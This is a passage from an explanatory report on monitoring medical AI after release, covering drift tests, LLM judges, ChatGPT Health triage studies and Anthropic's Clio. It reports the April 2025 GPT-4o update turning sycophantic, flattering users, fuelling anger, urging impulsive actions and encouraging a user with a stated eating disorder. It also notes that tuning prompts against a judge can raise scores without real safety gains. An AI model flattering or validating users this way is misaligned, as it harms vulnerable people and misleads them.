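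The researchers simulated several policies for approving updates. In one simulation, the maker's proposed updates got steadily worse. In another, they improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version.

| Approval policy | Steadily worse proposals | Mixed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
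| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error limit | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal with the latest version allows bio-creep, while comparing it with the original prevents a fall far below the starting point but still lets the maker give up later improvements. The policy in the last row does well in both simulations. It requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and it limits the expected number of bad approvals over a given period (to 0.2 in these simulations). Each test uses up part of that allowance, so a maker that proposes many updates faces stricter tests. A variant increases the allowance when the maker proves a real improvement.

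A strict approval policy delays good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, approving them all gave an average sensitivity of 79.0% over the period, compared with 75.3% under the strict policy and 68.2% with no updates. The strict policy therefore lost about a third of the possible gain.

The guarantee also requires the data to keep the same distribution throughout, although dataset shift is one of the main reasons to update, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, which version performed better kept changing over time, and average sensitivity was 68.7% under the strict policy and 71.2% with no updates. They suggest that experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

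### Updates that users did not choose

Installing one model in a hospital can change the performance of another. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, a model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if developers built it after a model for predicting kidney injury was already in use. By preventing kidney injuries, use of the first model had also prevented some of the deaths that the second needed in its training data. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other's prediction out of date.

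Products built on language models are also vulnerable to changes made by the model's supplier. If a clinic buys a chatbot from a company that rents the underlying model, a change by the supplier can alter the chatbot's advice even though neither the clinic nor the vendor has touched the product. ChatGPT's users similarly saw its responses change when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025. Tzanis and Klontzas ran the agents in ReclAIm, a tool meant to keep other models working, on a version of ChatGPT accessed over the internet, so a change by OpenAI could affect that tool too.

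Recalibration can't repair a chatbot's written advice, because there is no predicted risk to adjust. The clinic or vendor could instead keep a set of test cases and run them whenever the supplier announces a change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones. If an update causes unsafe advice in one case in 50, a set of 200 representative cases has a 98% chance of including at least one such case. If it does so in one case in 1,000, the chance is 18%. Replies can also vary between runs, so a tester should run each case several times. A contract that lets the vendor stay on a fixed version would give it time to run these tests before patients see the new version.

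### Testing an update before releasing it

An update replaces the system that the organisation tested, so some of the earlier results no longer apply. How much testing to repeat depends on what changed. An intercept shift doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it may be enough to check calibration and count how many alerts the new predictions will trigger. A refitted model can rank patients differently, so it needs another silent trial. If a replacement gives its advice in a new form, such as a written explanation instead of a score, the organisation should also test whether users still catch its mistakes.

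A predetermined change control plan can spare the maker a new application to the regulator, but the updated model still needs these tests. An organisation that relies on updating still has to validate, since each update is a new release. It also needs monitoring to detect when an update is due and to supply recent cases for the test.

Testing each new version takes resources, which is a reason not to update more often than necessary. In the replay of hospital admissions, retraining every six months instead of every three would have halved the number of new versions to test without reducing accuracy.

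## Methods for detecting degradation and how they perform in tests

The surest way to detect a fall in a model's performance is to compare a sample of its output with labels, but labels take staff time and may arrive late. Researchers have therefore developed methods that need few or no labels, and recent studies have tested several of them on medical data.

### Reviewing a sample of alerts

Suppose 30% of a hospital's alerts were correct at release, and the hospital wants to know whether that share has fallen to 20%. Reviewers read the charts behind n randomly chosen alerts and count how many were correct. The number they need is

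n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ = 0.3 and p₁ = 0.2. Setting z₁ = 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. The answer is about 119 alerts. Detecting a fall to 25% takes about 500, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

Reviewers who check ten alerts a week need 12 weeks to check 119. The fast-detection case in the earlier illustrative calculation of harm allowed only ten weeks to find and repair a fault.

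Missed cases are harder to monitor. In the first section's example, 100 of the 8,650 patients the alert didn't flag were sick, or 1.2%. If sensitivity dropped from 80% to 60%, that share would rise to 2.3%, and reviewers would have to read about 700 unflagged patients' charts to detect the change. Reviewing alerts would take less work, since positive predictive value would drop to 24% and reviewers could detect that with about 340 reviews. But they couldn't tell from those reviews whether sensitivity or prevalence had fallen.

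### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart uses each review as soon as it is available, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for a full sample. After each reviewed alert, the hospital updates a score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + w).

The weight w compares how likely the result would be at a predictive value of 20% with how likely it would be at 30%. For a correct alert it is ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.405, and for a false alert it is ln(0.8/0.7) = +0.134. The score starts at zero and never drops below it.

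| Reviewed alert | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | 0.134 |
| 2 | False | 0.268 |
| 3 | Correct | 0 |
| 4 | False | 0.134 |
| 5 | False | 0.268 |
| 6 | False | 0.402 |
| 7 | False | 0.536 |

As long as 30% of alerts are correct, the weights average −0.028, so the score keeps returning to zero. If that share drops to 20%, they average +0.026 and the score tends to climb. The hospital investigates when the score reaches a threshold.

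By a rough calculation, a threshold of 3 produces one false alarm per 700 to 800 reviewed alerts and detects the fall to 20% after about 90 alerts. At ten reviews a week, that is one false alarm about every year and a half and a detection delay of about nine weeks. Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts the delay to about 50 alerts but raises the false alarm rate to about one per 200. With a threshold of 3, the chart would need about 200 alerts to detect a smaller fall in predictive value, to 25%.

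### Repeated looks and sequential tests

The 5% false-alarm rate in the sample-size formula applies to a single test. If a hospital runs a separate test on new alerts every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If each weekly test also reuses all the earlier data, the chance rises more slowly but still approaches 100% as testing continues.

Chance variation can also trigger informal rules, such as the 5% threshold that Tzanis and Klontzas used in ReclAIm. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the 200 test images in one class. On another 200 images of the same kind, chance alone will lower that score by more than 5% about 7% of the time. ReclAIm checked several measures for each class, which made a false alarm more likely. Chance may therefore explain some of the declines it found in images from the same dataset.

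Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often anyone looks. One way to understand them is as a bet against the claim that 30% of alerts are still correct. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 0.2/0.3 after each correct alert and by 0.8/0.7 after each false one. If the claim is true, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average, because

0.3 × (0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × (0.8/0.7) = 1.

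The probability that such a stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a hospital that raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The logarithms of these two factors are the CUSUM weights, and the logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, the threshold used above. Unlike the stake, the CUSUM score can't fall below zero, so chance will eventually push it over the threshold and raise a false alarm. The stake shrinks while the model works well. After 500 alerts at 30%, a typical stake would be so small that detecting a fall to 20% would take more than 600 further alerts, compared with about 90 for the CUSUM chart. With these simple versions, a hospital has to choose between a lifetime guarantee against false alarms and quick detection of a late fall.

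*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents sequential tests that track a model's error rate or another loss that the user chooses. The user also sets a tolerance, so a change in the data that barely affects errors doesn't trigger an alarm. The tests still work if labels arrive late or for only some of the cases, but this delays the alarm.

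Small increases in error take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method for detecting harmful changes and shows that its expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase.

No sequential test can correct misleading labels. Treatment confounding, for example, could trigger an alarm even if the model is as good as ever.

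### Tests for changes in the data

A two-sample test compares recent cases with a reference set from a period when the model worked well. It needs no labels. A common version, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much more similar cases are within each set than between the two sets. The software then shuffles cases between the sets many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

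Such a test suits faults like the change from JPEG to PNG that disabled the kidney-ultrasound model, because it can detect that the new images differ before anyone knows which infants needed surgery. It is less clear how well the test detects gradual changes in patients.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They tracked the AUC of a model that checked each image for 14 findings, and ran a two-sample test on compressed versions of the images together with the model's outputs.

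When COVID-19 reached the hospitals in March 2020, the model's AUC hardly changed. The two-sample test detected a change in the data, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect such changes. But the experiment can't show that detecting the change would have protected patients, since the model's measured performance hadn't fallen.

The steady AUC doesn't prove the model was safe, either. COVID-19 was not one of the model's 14 findings, and the labels came from software that read radiologists' reports. The AUC might not have changed even if the model was giving doctors false reassurance about COVID-19 patients. The researchers also didn't correct for repeated testing, so some of the alarms could have been due to chance.

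Kore and colleagues then made artificial changes by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The combined test detected a change when they replaced 5% of the sample with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% for it to detect a change with patients aged 65 or over, and 40% with men. With samples of 500 images, the test didn't detect a change even when they replaced 50% with images from men.

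If half of the original patients were men, replacing 40% of the sample with men would raise their share to 70%. Someone counting the men among 100 patients would almost certainly notice the change. A hospital should therefore count what it already records, such as age, sex, scanner and ward, before it relies on a general test of the images. Operational logs can be just as informative. Kadoury and colleagues report that 92 of 607 runs of the heart models at the Montreal Heart Institute failed over about six weeks, all because the study lacked the type of image the model needed.

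Counting works only for recorded attributes. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) gives the example of a model that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its developers may have tested it on images from many clinics, but hospitals with poorer cameras may use it most. If the model works less well on their images, its accuracy in use will be below the published figure. The attributes that define such groups are often unmeasured or unknown.

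Input monitoring can also help a hospital choose which cases to label. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that reviews 90 men and 10 women each month to match its patient mix. Suppose the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. If the mix changed to 10% men and 90% women, the true error rate would rise from 9.2% to 18.8%, but the monthly review would still show 9.2%. By monitoring the patient mix, the hospital could detect the change and adjust its sample.

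### A test on hospital records

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. A two-sample test compared the model's recent predictions with earlier ones over a rolling 14-day window, so it could raise an alarm before the outcomes were known.

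The test detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The model had become less accurate for some patients, and after the BNP change its AUC fell by 0.26 among people with nervous system diseases. The test also found differences between the data from academic and community hospitals. A model trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones.

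The method didn't detect a shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage. It may have missed a real shift, or the switch may have made little difference to the model's predictions. It also found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, although it found one in April 2020 using a 14-day window. Long windows can hide short disruptions, but shortening the window may leave too few patients to detect a small shift.

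Subasri and colleagues then used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and they report that it raised AUC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. That figure seems implausible. AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have averaged at most 0.56, but it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on data from 2019 and 2020 in the diagnostic groups they describe. They also report the best result from many settings of the retraining rule, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

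### Changes that do no harm

A test can be very good at detecting change and still give a hospital little information about harm. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that decides whether a tissue image shows a tumour by comparing it with two written descriptions. They used images from three hospitals with the same type of scanner as the reference set, then ran the model on images from two hospitals with other scanners.

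| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of input shift, as a multiple of normal variation | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The input shift in the table is the Mahalanobis distance, one of four measures that Guan and Zhou used. All four flagged both hospitals. The Mahalanobis distance was twice as large at Hospital 5, where the model got slightly better, as at the other hospital, where it got much worse. Switching off the model whenever the images looked different would have deprived Hospital 5 of a useful tool.

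Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) show in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that a monitor can react to a change that doesn't affect a model's outputs. The last step of each chest X-ray model they studied combines 1,024 internal numbers into the outputs, and some changes to those numbers cancel out. If an output depended only on A − B, for instance, adding 5 to both A and B would leave it the same. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

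The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them, adding noise or rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Fewer alarms aren't necessarily better, so they also checked which signals predicted harm.

The best predictor of harm depended on how harm was measured. For the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, the best predictor was the change in the average predicted probability. Signals from the model's internal numbers did no better than assuming that every alteration did an average amount of damage. But one of those signals best predicted a loss of AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. A hospital that uses predicted risks may therefore need a different monitor from one that uses only the ranking.

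This shows how the monitors perform under artificial conditions more than what would happen in any hospital. Neither X-ray model reached the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance.

### Estimates from the model's own confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its accuracy can be estimated from its predictions. When patients who trigger alerts have an average predicted risk of 30%, about 30% of the alerts should be correct, so a fall in that average suggests a fall in positive predictive value. The hospital can calculate the average on the day the alerts fire.

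Guan and Zhou's confidence index works in a similar way. For n images with predicted tumour probabilities pᵢ, it is

C = (2/n) × Σ|pᵢ − 0.5|.

The measure equals 0 if every prediction is 50%, and 1 if every prediction is either 0% or 100%. As the table shows, it fell at the hospital where the model got worse and rose at the other hospital.

This is promising but is based on only two hospitals. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each, but Hospital 4 had only 34,904 images and Hospital 5 had 85,054, so the batches overlapped and can't count as 40 separate tests. In addition, half of the images in every batch showed tumours. In ordinary use that share can vary, which could change the index without any loss of accuracy.

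Developers can also train a second model to predict where the first will be wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, track the share of cases with a high predicted error and apply a sequential test to limit false alarms. But the second model needs labelled cases for training, and it may be wrong about new ones.

These methods fail if the relation between inputs and outcome changes. EuroSCORE's average predicted risk rose while observed mortality fell, so an estimate based on its own predictions would have indicated that heart surgery was becoming more dangerous.

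If a new treatment halves patients' risk but they look the same as before, the model's inputs and outputs stay the same. Collecting more of those inputs and outputs would not reveal the change. Detecting it requires outcomes or another source of information, such as news of the treatment.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels. Suppose a language model reads the charts behind 2,000 sepsis alerts and judges 34% of the alerts to be correct. Clinicians then review a random 100 of them. In that sample the language model accepts 36 alerts and the clinicians accept 30, so the machine's figure is about 6 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is

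34% + (30% − 36%) = 28%.

The benefit depends on how often the machine and the clinicians agree. If they disagree on ten of the 100 alerts, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 6.4 points. With the clinicians' 100 labels alone, the margin would be about 9 points, and clinicians would have to review about 195 alerts to reduce it to 6.4. If the machine's labels were no better than guesses, they would not reduce the number of reviews needed.

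Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend this method to hospitals with several machine labellers that differ in cost and accuracy. For each case, their method chooses which labellers to use and how likely a clinician is to review the result. It selects difficult cases for review more often. To keep this from biasing the estimate, it gives each reviewed case a weight of 1/π, where π was the case's chance of selection. If f is the machine label, Y is the clinician's label and ξ is 1 for a reviewed case and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of

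f + (Y − f) × ξ / π

over all cases. (The full method also adjusts how much weight each machine label receives.)

Brawand and colleagues compared two methods that select difficult cases, one of which uses only one machine labeller. They measured the width of the confidence intervals each method produced on the same budget.

| Task | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|
| Checking AI summaries of laboratory results | about 10% |
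| Estimating how common an underactive thyroid is | up to about 40% |
| Checking statements in accounts of hospital stays | about 15% |

The reductions in interval width were largest when few labels were available. With more labels, the reduction fell to about 20% in the thyroid task and disappeared in the task on hospital stays. Since the width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, a 10% reduction saves about a fifth of the labels needed to reach a given width, and a 40% reduction saves almost two-thirds.

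These savings don't include the labelled cases needed to set up the method. The tests also measured how precisely it estimates a rate at one time, not how quickly it detects a change. Brawand and colleagues warn that drift would make the stored difficulty estimates outdated. Clinicians would then spend time on the wrong cases, so the intervals could widen.

Prediction-powered inference can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which the methods without labels can't do. But the human labels must be recent. A hospital that corrects this year's machine labels with last year's reviews assumes that the machine still makes the same mistakes.

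### Monitoring written advice

A chatbot's reply has no single correct version, so clinicians can read a random sample of replies together with the patient's information and judge whether each is correct, complete and safe. Detecting rare faults this way requires large samples. If reviewers find nothing unsafe in 300 replies, the true rate of unsafe replies could still be as high as 1%.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three urologists using the same guidelines reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. An organisation therefore needs several reviewers to assess at least some of the same replies, or it may mistake a change of reviewer for a change in the chatbot.

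Users' complaints can help reviewers decide where to look. Of the 140 negative ratings that Kadoury and colleagues collected in Montreal, 41 concerned a missed finding and 19 concerned the wrong images or the wrong side of the body.

A clinic can rerun the same test cases, known as a fixed regression set, to catch a supplier's changes to a chatbot. The set may not include the questions people now ask. Developers who keep adjusting the chatbot until it passes may improve only its answers to the test questions.

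The largest systems produce more output than experts can review. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, one vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. Organisations have therefore begun to use language models as judges to grade each note or reply against written criteria.

Judges are poor at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs that detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. This is a serious weakness when, for example, a note leaves out advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Asking the judges to check for completeness hardly helped, but they did better when they had to check each fact in the transcript against the note.

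In an evaluation of a system for children's care, judges that had to pass or fail each answer passed 89% to 100% of those that doctors considered unsafe. Suppose a judge passes 89% of unsafe answers and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If the share of unsafe answers doubles from 1% to 2%, the share that the judge fails rises only from 5.06% to 5.12%, a change that nobody watching a dashboard of its verdicts would notice.

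An automated judge can agree with doctors on most replies and still miss the unsafe ones. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a judge that passes everything agrees with the doctors 95% of the time. The organisation needs to know what share of unsafe replies the judge detects, so doctors should review a random sample of the replies it passed. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict first, because automation bias could lead them to agree with it.

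Combining several judges may not solve the problem. In the same evaluation of children's care, panels of different models agreed with doctors no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with each other more than with the doctors, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

### When the judge changes

A judge can change if its supplier updates the underlying model or its operators revise its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An organisation that made such a change mid-year could easily conclude that its notes had got much worse.

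To check whether the judge itself has changed, the organisation can have it rescore old replies that clinicians have already labelled. The replies haven't changed, so a clear shift in the scores must come from the judge. If the scores hold steady but clinicians increasingly disagree with the judge about new replies, the cause is more likely to be a change in the chatbot or in the questions people ask. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose tracking this disagreement with a CUSUM chart. They also recommend reviewing some cases in which the judge and clinicians agree, because the chart would miss errors that both make.

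A judge becomes less useful as a monitor if developers also use it to improve the system. If they keep whichever instructions earn the highest scores, they may favor replies whose faults the judge fails to detect. In one study, new instructions cut the rate of unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to the judge, but they also cut the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. When measured with a judge from a different model family, the safety gain was only 13.1 points.

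Many organisations may not know how good their judges are. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges, and 13 of those studies didn't check the judges against any human expert. Their article is a perspective rather than an experiment, and they note that several of its claims rest mainly on preprints.

### Should monitoring have to meet a statistical standard?

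In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), Dolin, Li and colleagues argue that current monitoring is often manual, sporadic and reactive. They want hospitals to use methods that need few labels and have known rates of false alarms and missed changes. They also want separate tests for changes in the data and for falls in performance. The results from Hospital 5 support separate tests, since its images changed greatly but the model's accuracy did not fall.

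A stated error rate makes it easier to interpret a review that finds no significant fall in performance. A hospital that finds none after reviewing 20 alerts has learned very little, but one that reviews 119 knows it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%. Regulators could also compare two vendors' monitoring plans by how large a fall each would detect and how soon.

A small hospital may be unable to meet such a standard. If its model fires two alerts a week, collecting 119 takes more than a year. Several hospitals could pool their reviews, but a fault at just one, such as a broken data feed, would then be harder to find.

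Large hospitals have the opposite problem of running too many tests. If a hospital tracks ten measures for each of 20 models, it runs 200 tests in every round, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms. It could divide the 5% among all 200 tests, but then detecting the fall from 30% to 20% would take about 370 reviewed alerts instead of 119. A better plan is to choose in advance a few measures whose results would change what the hospital does.

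A statistically valid result can also be medically unimportant. With enough data, a test will detect a fall from 30% to 29%, which no nurse would notice. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method addresses this with a tolerance, but somebody has to decide how large a fall is acceptable, and that depends on the harm from missed cases and false alarms.

The guarantees depend on assumptions that hospitals may not meet. Most simple tests treat cases as independent, but one patient can trigger several alerts, and one faulty machine can affect everyone on a ward. Labels may also be wrong, so a test can stay within its guaranteed false-alarm rate on the recorded labels and still lead the hospital to wrong conclusions about its patients.

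Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. Kore and colleagues say that no trustworthy automated method can yet explain what has changed, and that hospitals need guidance on what to do after an alarm. Investigating alarms takes staff away from other work, so an organisation with few staff might reasonably prefer a crude count of alerts, checked every morning, to a rigorous test whose alarms it has no time to follow up.

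A hospital can test its monitoring plan before it releases the model. It could plant faults in past records, such as missing values, a changed unit of measurement or a group of patients whose outcomes have improved, then measure how long each fault takes to trigger an alarm. Running the same records without the faults would show how often staff should expect false alarms.

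## Failures and misuse of chat assistants found after release

Planting faults in past records tests a monitoring plan only against faults that somebody has thought of. This is a particular problem for chat assistants because people ask them about almost anything, so developers can't list in advance every way a reply might do harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI often updates the models behind ChatGPT without renaming them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

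OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

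The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable ratings and released the update.

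The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. In one example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT replied with slogans celebrating hunger. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even five days could have affected many of them. Neither account estimates how many acted on bad advice.

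Testing before release failed here, but a larger or longer A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The test measured whether users liked the replies, and flattery can make people like them more, so extra data could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers who noticed a problem had no measurement to weigh against the ratings. OpenAI could have given them one by testing how often the model agreed with the user on a set of prompts in which the user was plainly mistaken.

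Monitoring worked quickly, perhaps because the change was sudden, like the surge in sepsis alerts that nurses in Michigan noticed. Users might have taken much longer to object if the sycophancy had built up over a dozen small updates. OpenAI could also easily undo the change because it still had the old version.

Afterwards, in May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even if A/B results looked good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to let volunteers try some updates early. These commitments don't show how OpenAI tested later releases. All of these checks take place before general release, so a fault found through monitoring led mainly to more validation.

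### Independent tests of health assistants

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether it could tell how urgently a patient needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, with two versions of each, one giving only symptoms and the other adding findings such as blood tests. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included misleading comments such as a friend's reassurance. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

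The emergency department was the only right answer for four of the 60 versions. In 33 of the 64 responses to these four (52%), ChatGPT Health instead advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The four versions covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers tested four more familiar emergencies separately.

| Emergency | Responses | Not sent to the emergency department |
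|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The 52% comes from the first two rows, and the rate across all six conditions is 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misjudges real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies people ask it about. ChatGPT Health also recommended unnecessary medical care in 65% of responses about problems that patients could have monitored at home.

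The team then tested 14 messages from patients with suicidal thoughts, and a banner linking to a crisis line appeared for only four. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message added normal test results. Medical Economics cites OpenAI's figure that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicide risk, so an unreliable banner could affect many people. A developer could find this kind of fault before release by sending pairs of messages that differ only in an irrelevant detail.

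OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design didn't reflect typical health conversations in ChatGPT and gave a misleading picture of the chatbot's performance. Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* adds that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot was designed for follow-up questions, but the test allowed only one reply.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the format mattered. The researchers gave the original scenarios to six general models, not including ChatGPT Health, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

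| Message | Answer | Answers within the acceptable range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Chosen from four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Chosen from four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models' free-text answers often gave a conditional plan, such as seeing a doctor that day and going to the emergency department if a ketone reading was high. Two language models scored each answer by its main recommendation, so they counted such a plan as under-triage. All the free-text answers that they scored as too slow for the emergencies recommended care the same day. Whether such advice is safe depends on whether the patient owns a ketone meter and uses it.

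The two teams also disagree about the asthma cases, which account for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that no experienced clinician would delay care for such patients. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro's team didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences.

These results support OpenAI's objection that the format affects the score, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe in ordinary use. Neither team let a model ask a question and receive an answer. In Bean and colleagues' trial, members of the public still did poorly when they could hold whole conversations with older chatbots. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance. Developers could run these tests before release.

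The original test took three days and needed no patients, so OpenAI could have run something similar before the launch. Independent researchers had to wait for the public release and published their results almost seven weeks later.

In a newer test, run in July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three general assistants in two rounds (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). The models answered in their own words, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

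| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage of high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Clinically consistent answers in both rounds | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

A third of the questions described emergencies, which is probably far more than in everyday use, so the overall error rates are likely higher than a typical user would see. The rates for emergencies come from only 50 questions. ChatGPT's 8% represents four answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Still, all three assistants sometimes gave advice that was not urgent enough, and the error rates seemed to depend on the assistant.

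### Analysing conversations with Clio

A test set contains only the situations its authors chose. Developers can look for other situations in real conversations, but those conversations contain private information and are far too numerous for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, uses language models to analyse conversations without showing them to analysts.

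Suppose a mother asks whether her daughter's asthma is bad enough to go to hospital, and mentions the girl's name and school. Clio reduces the conversation to a summary such as "asks whether a child's asthma needs urgent care". It then converts the summary into numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to group it with similar summaries. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A language model, instructed to leave out private details, writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain such details. Analysts see only the groups left after these steps, which Clio arranges under broader headings.

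Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a large developer can easily afford.

In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out occasional leaks. If each group held at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 groups, and finding no leaks in 100 groups is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3%. Clio also lacks a formal guarantee of privacy, which is difficult to give for free-text descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates whether an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

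The minimum group size protects privacy but can hide rare problems. If the minimum were 50, a problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear only ten times in a run of 100,000, and Clio would discard those examples or absorb them into a broader group. Analysts would need about 500,000 conversations before the problem could form its own group.

### Conversations that may undermine users' judgement

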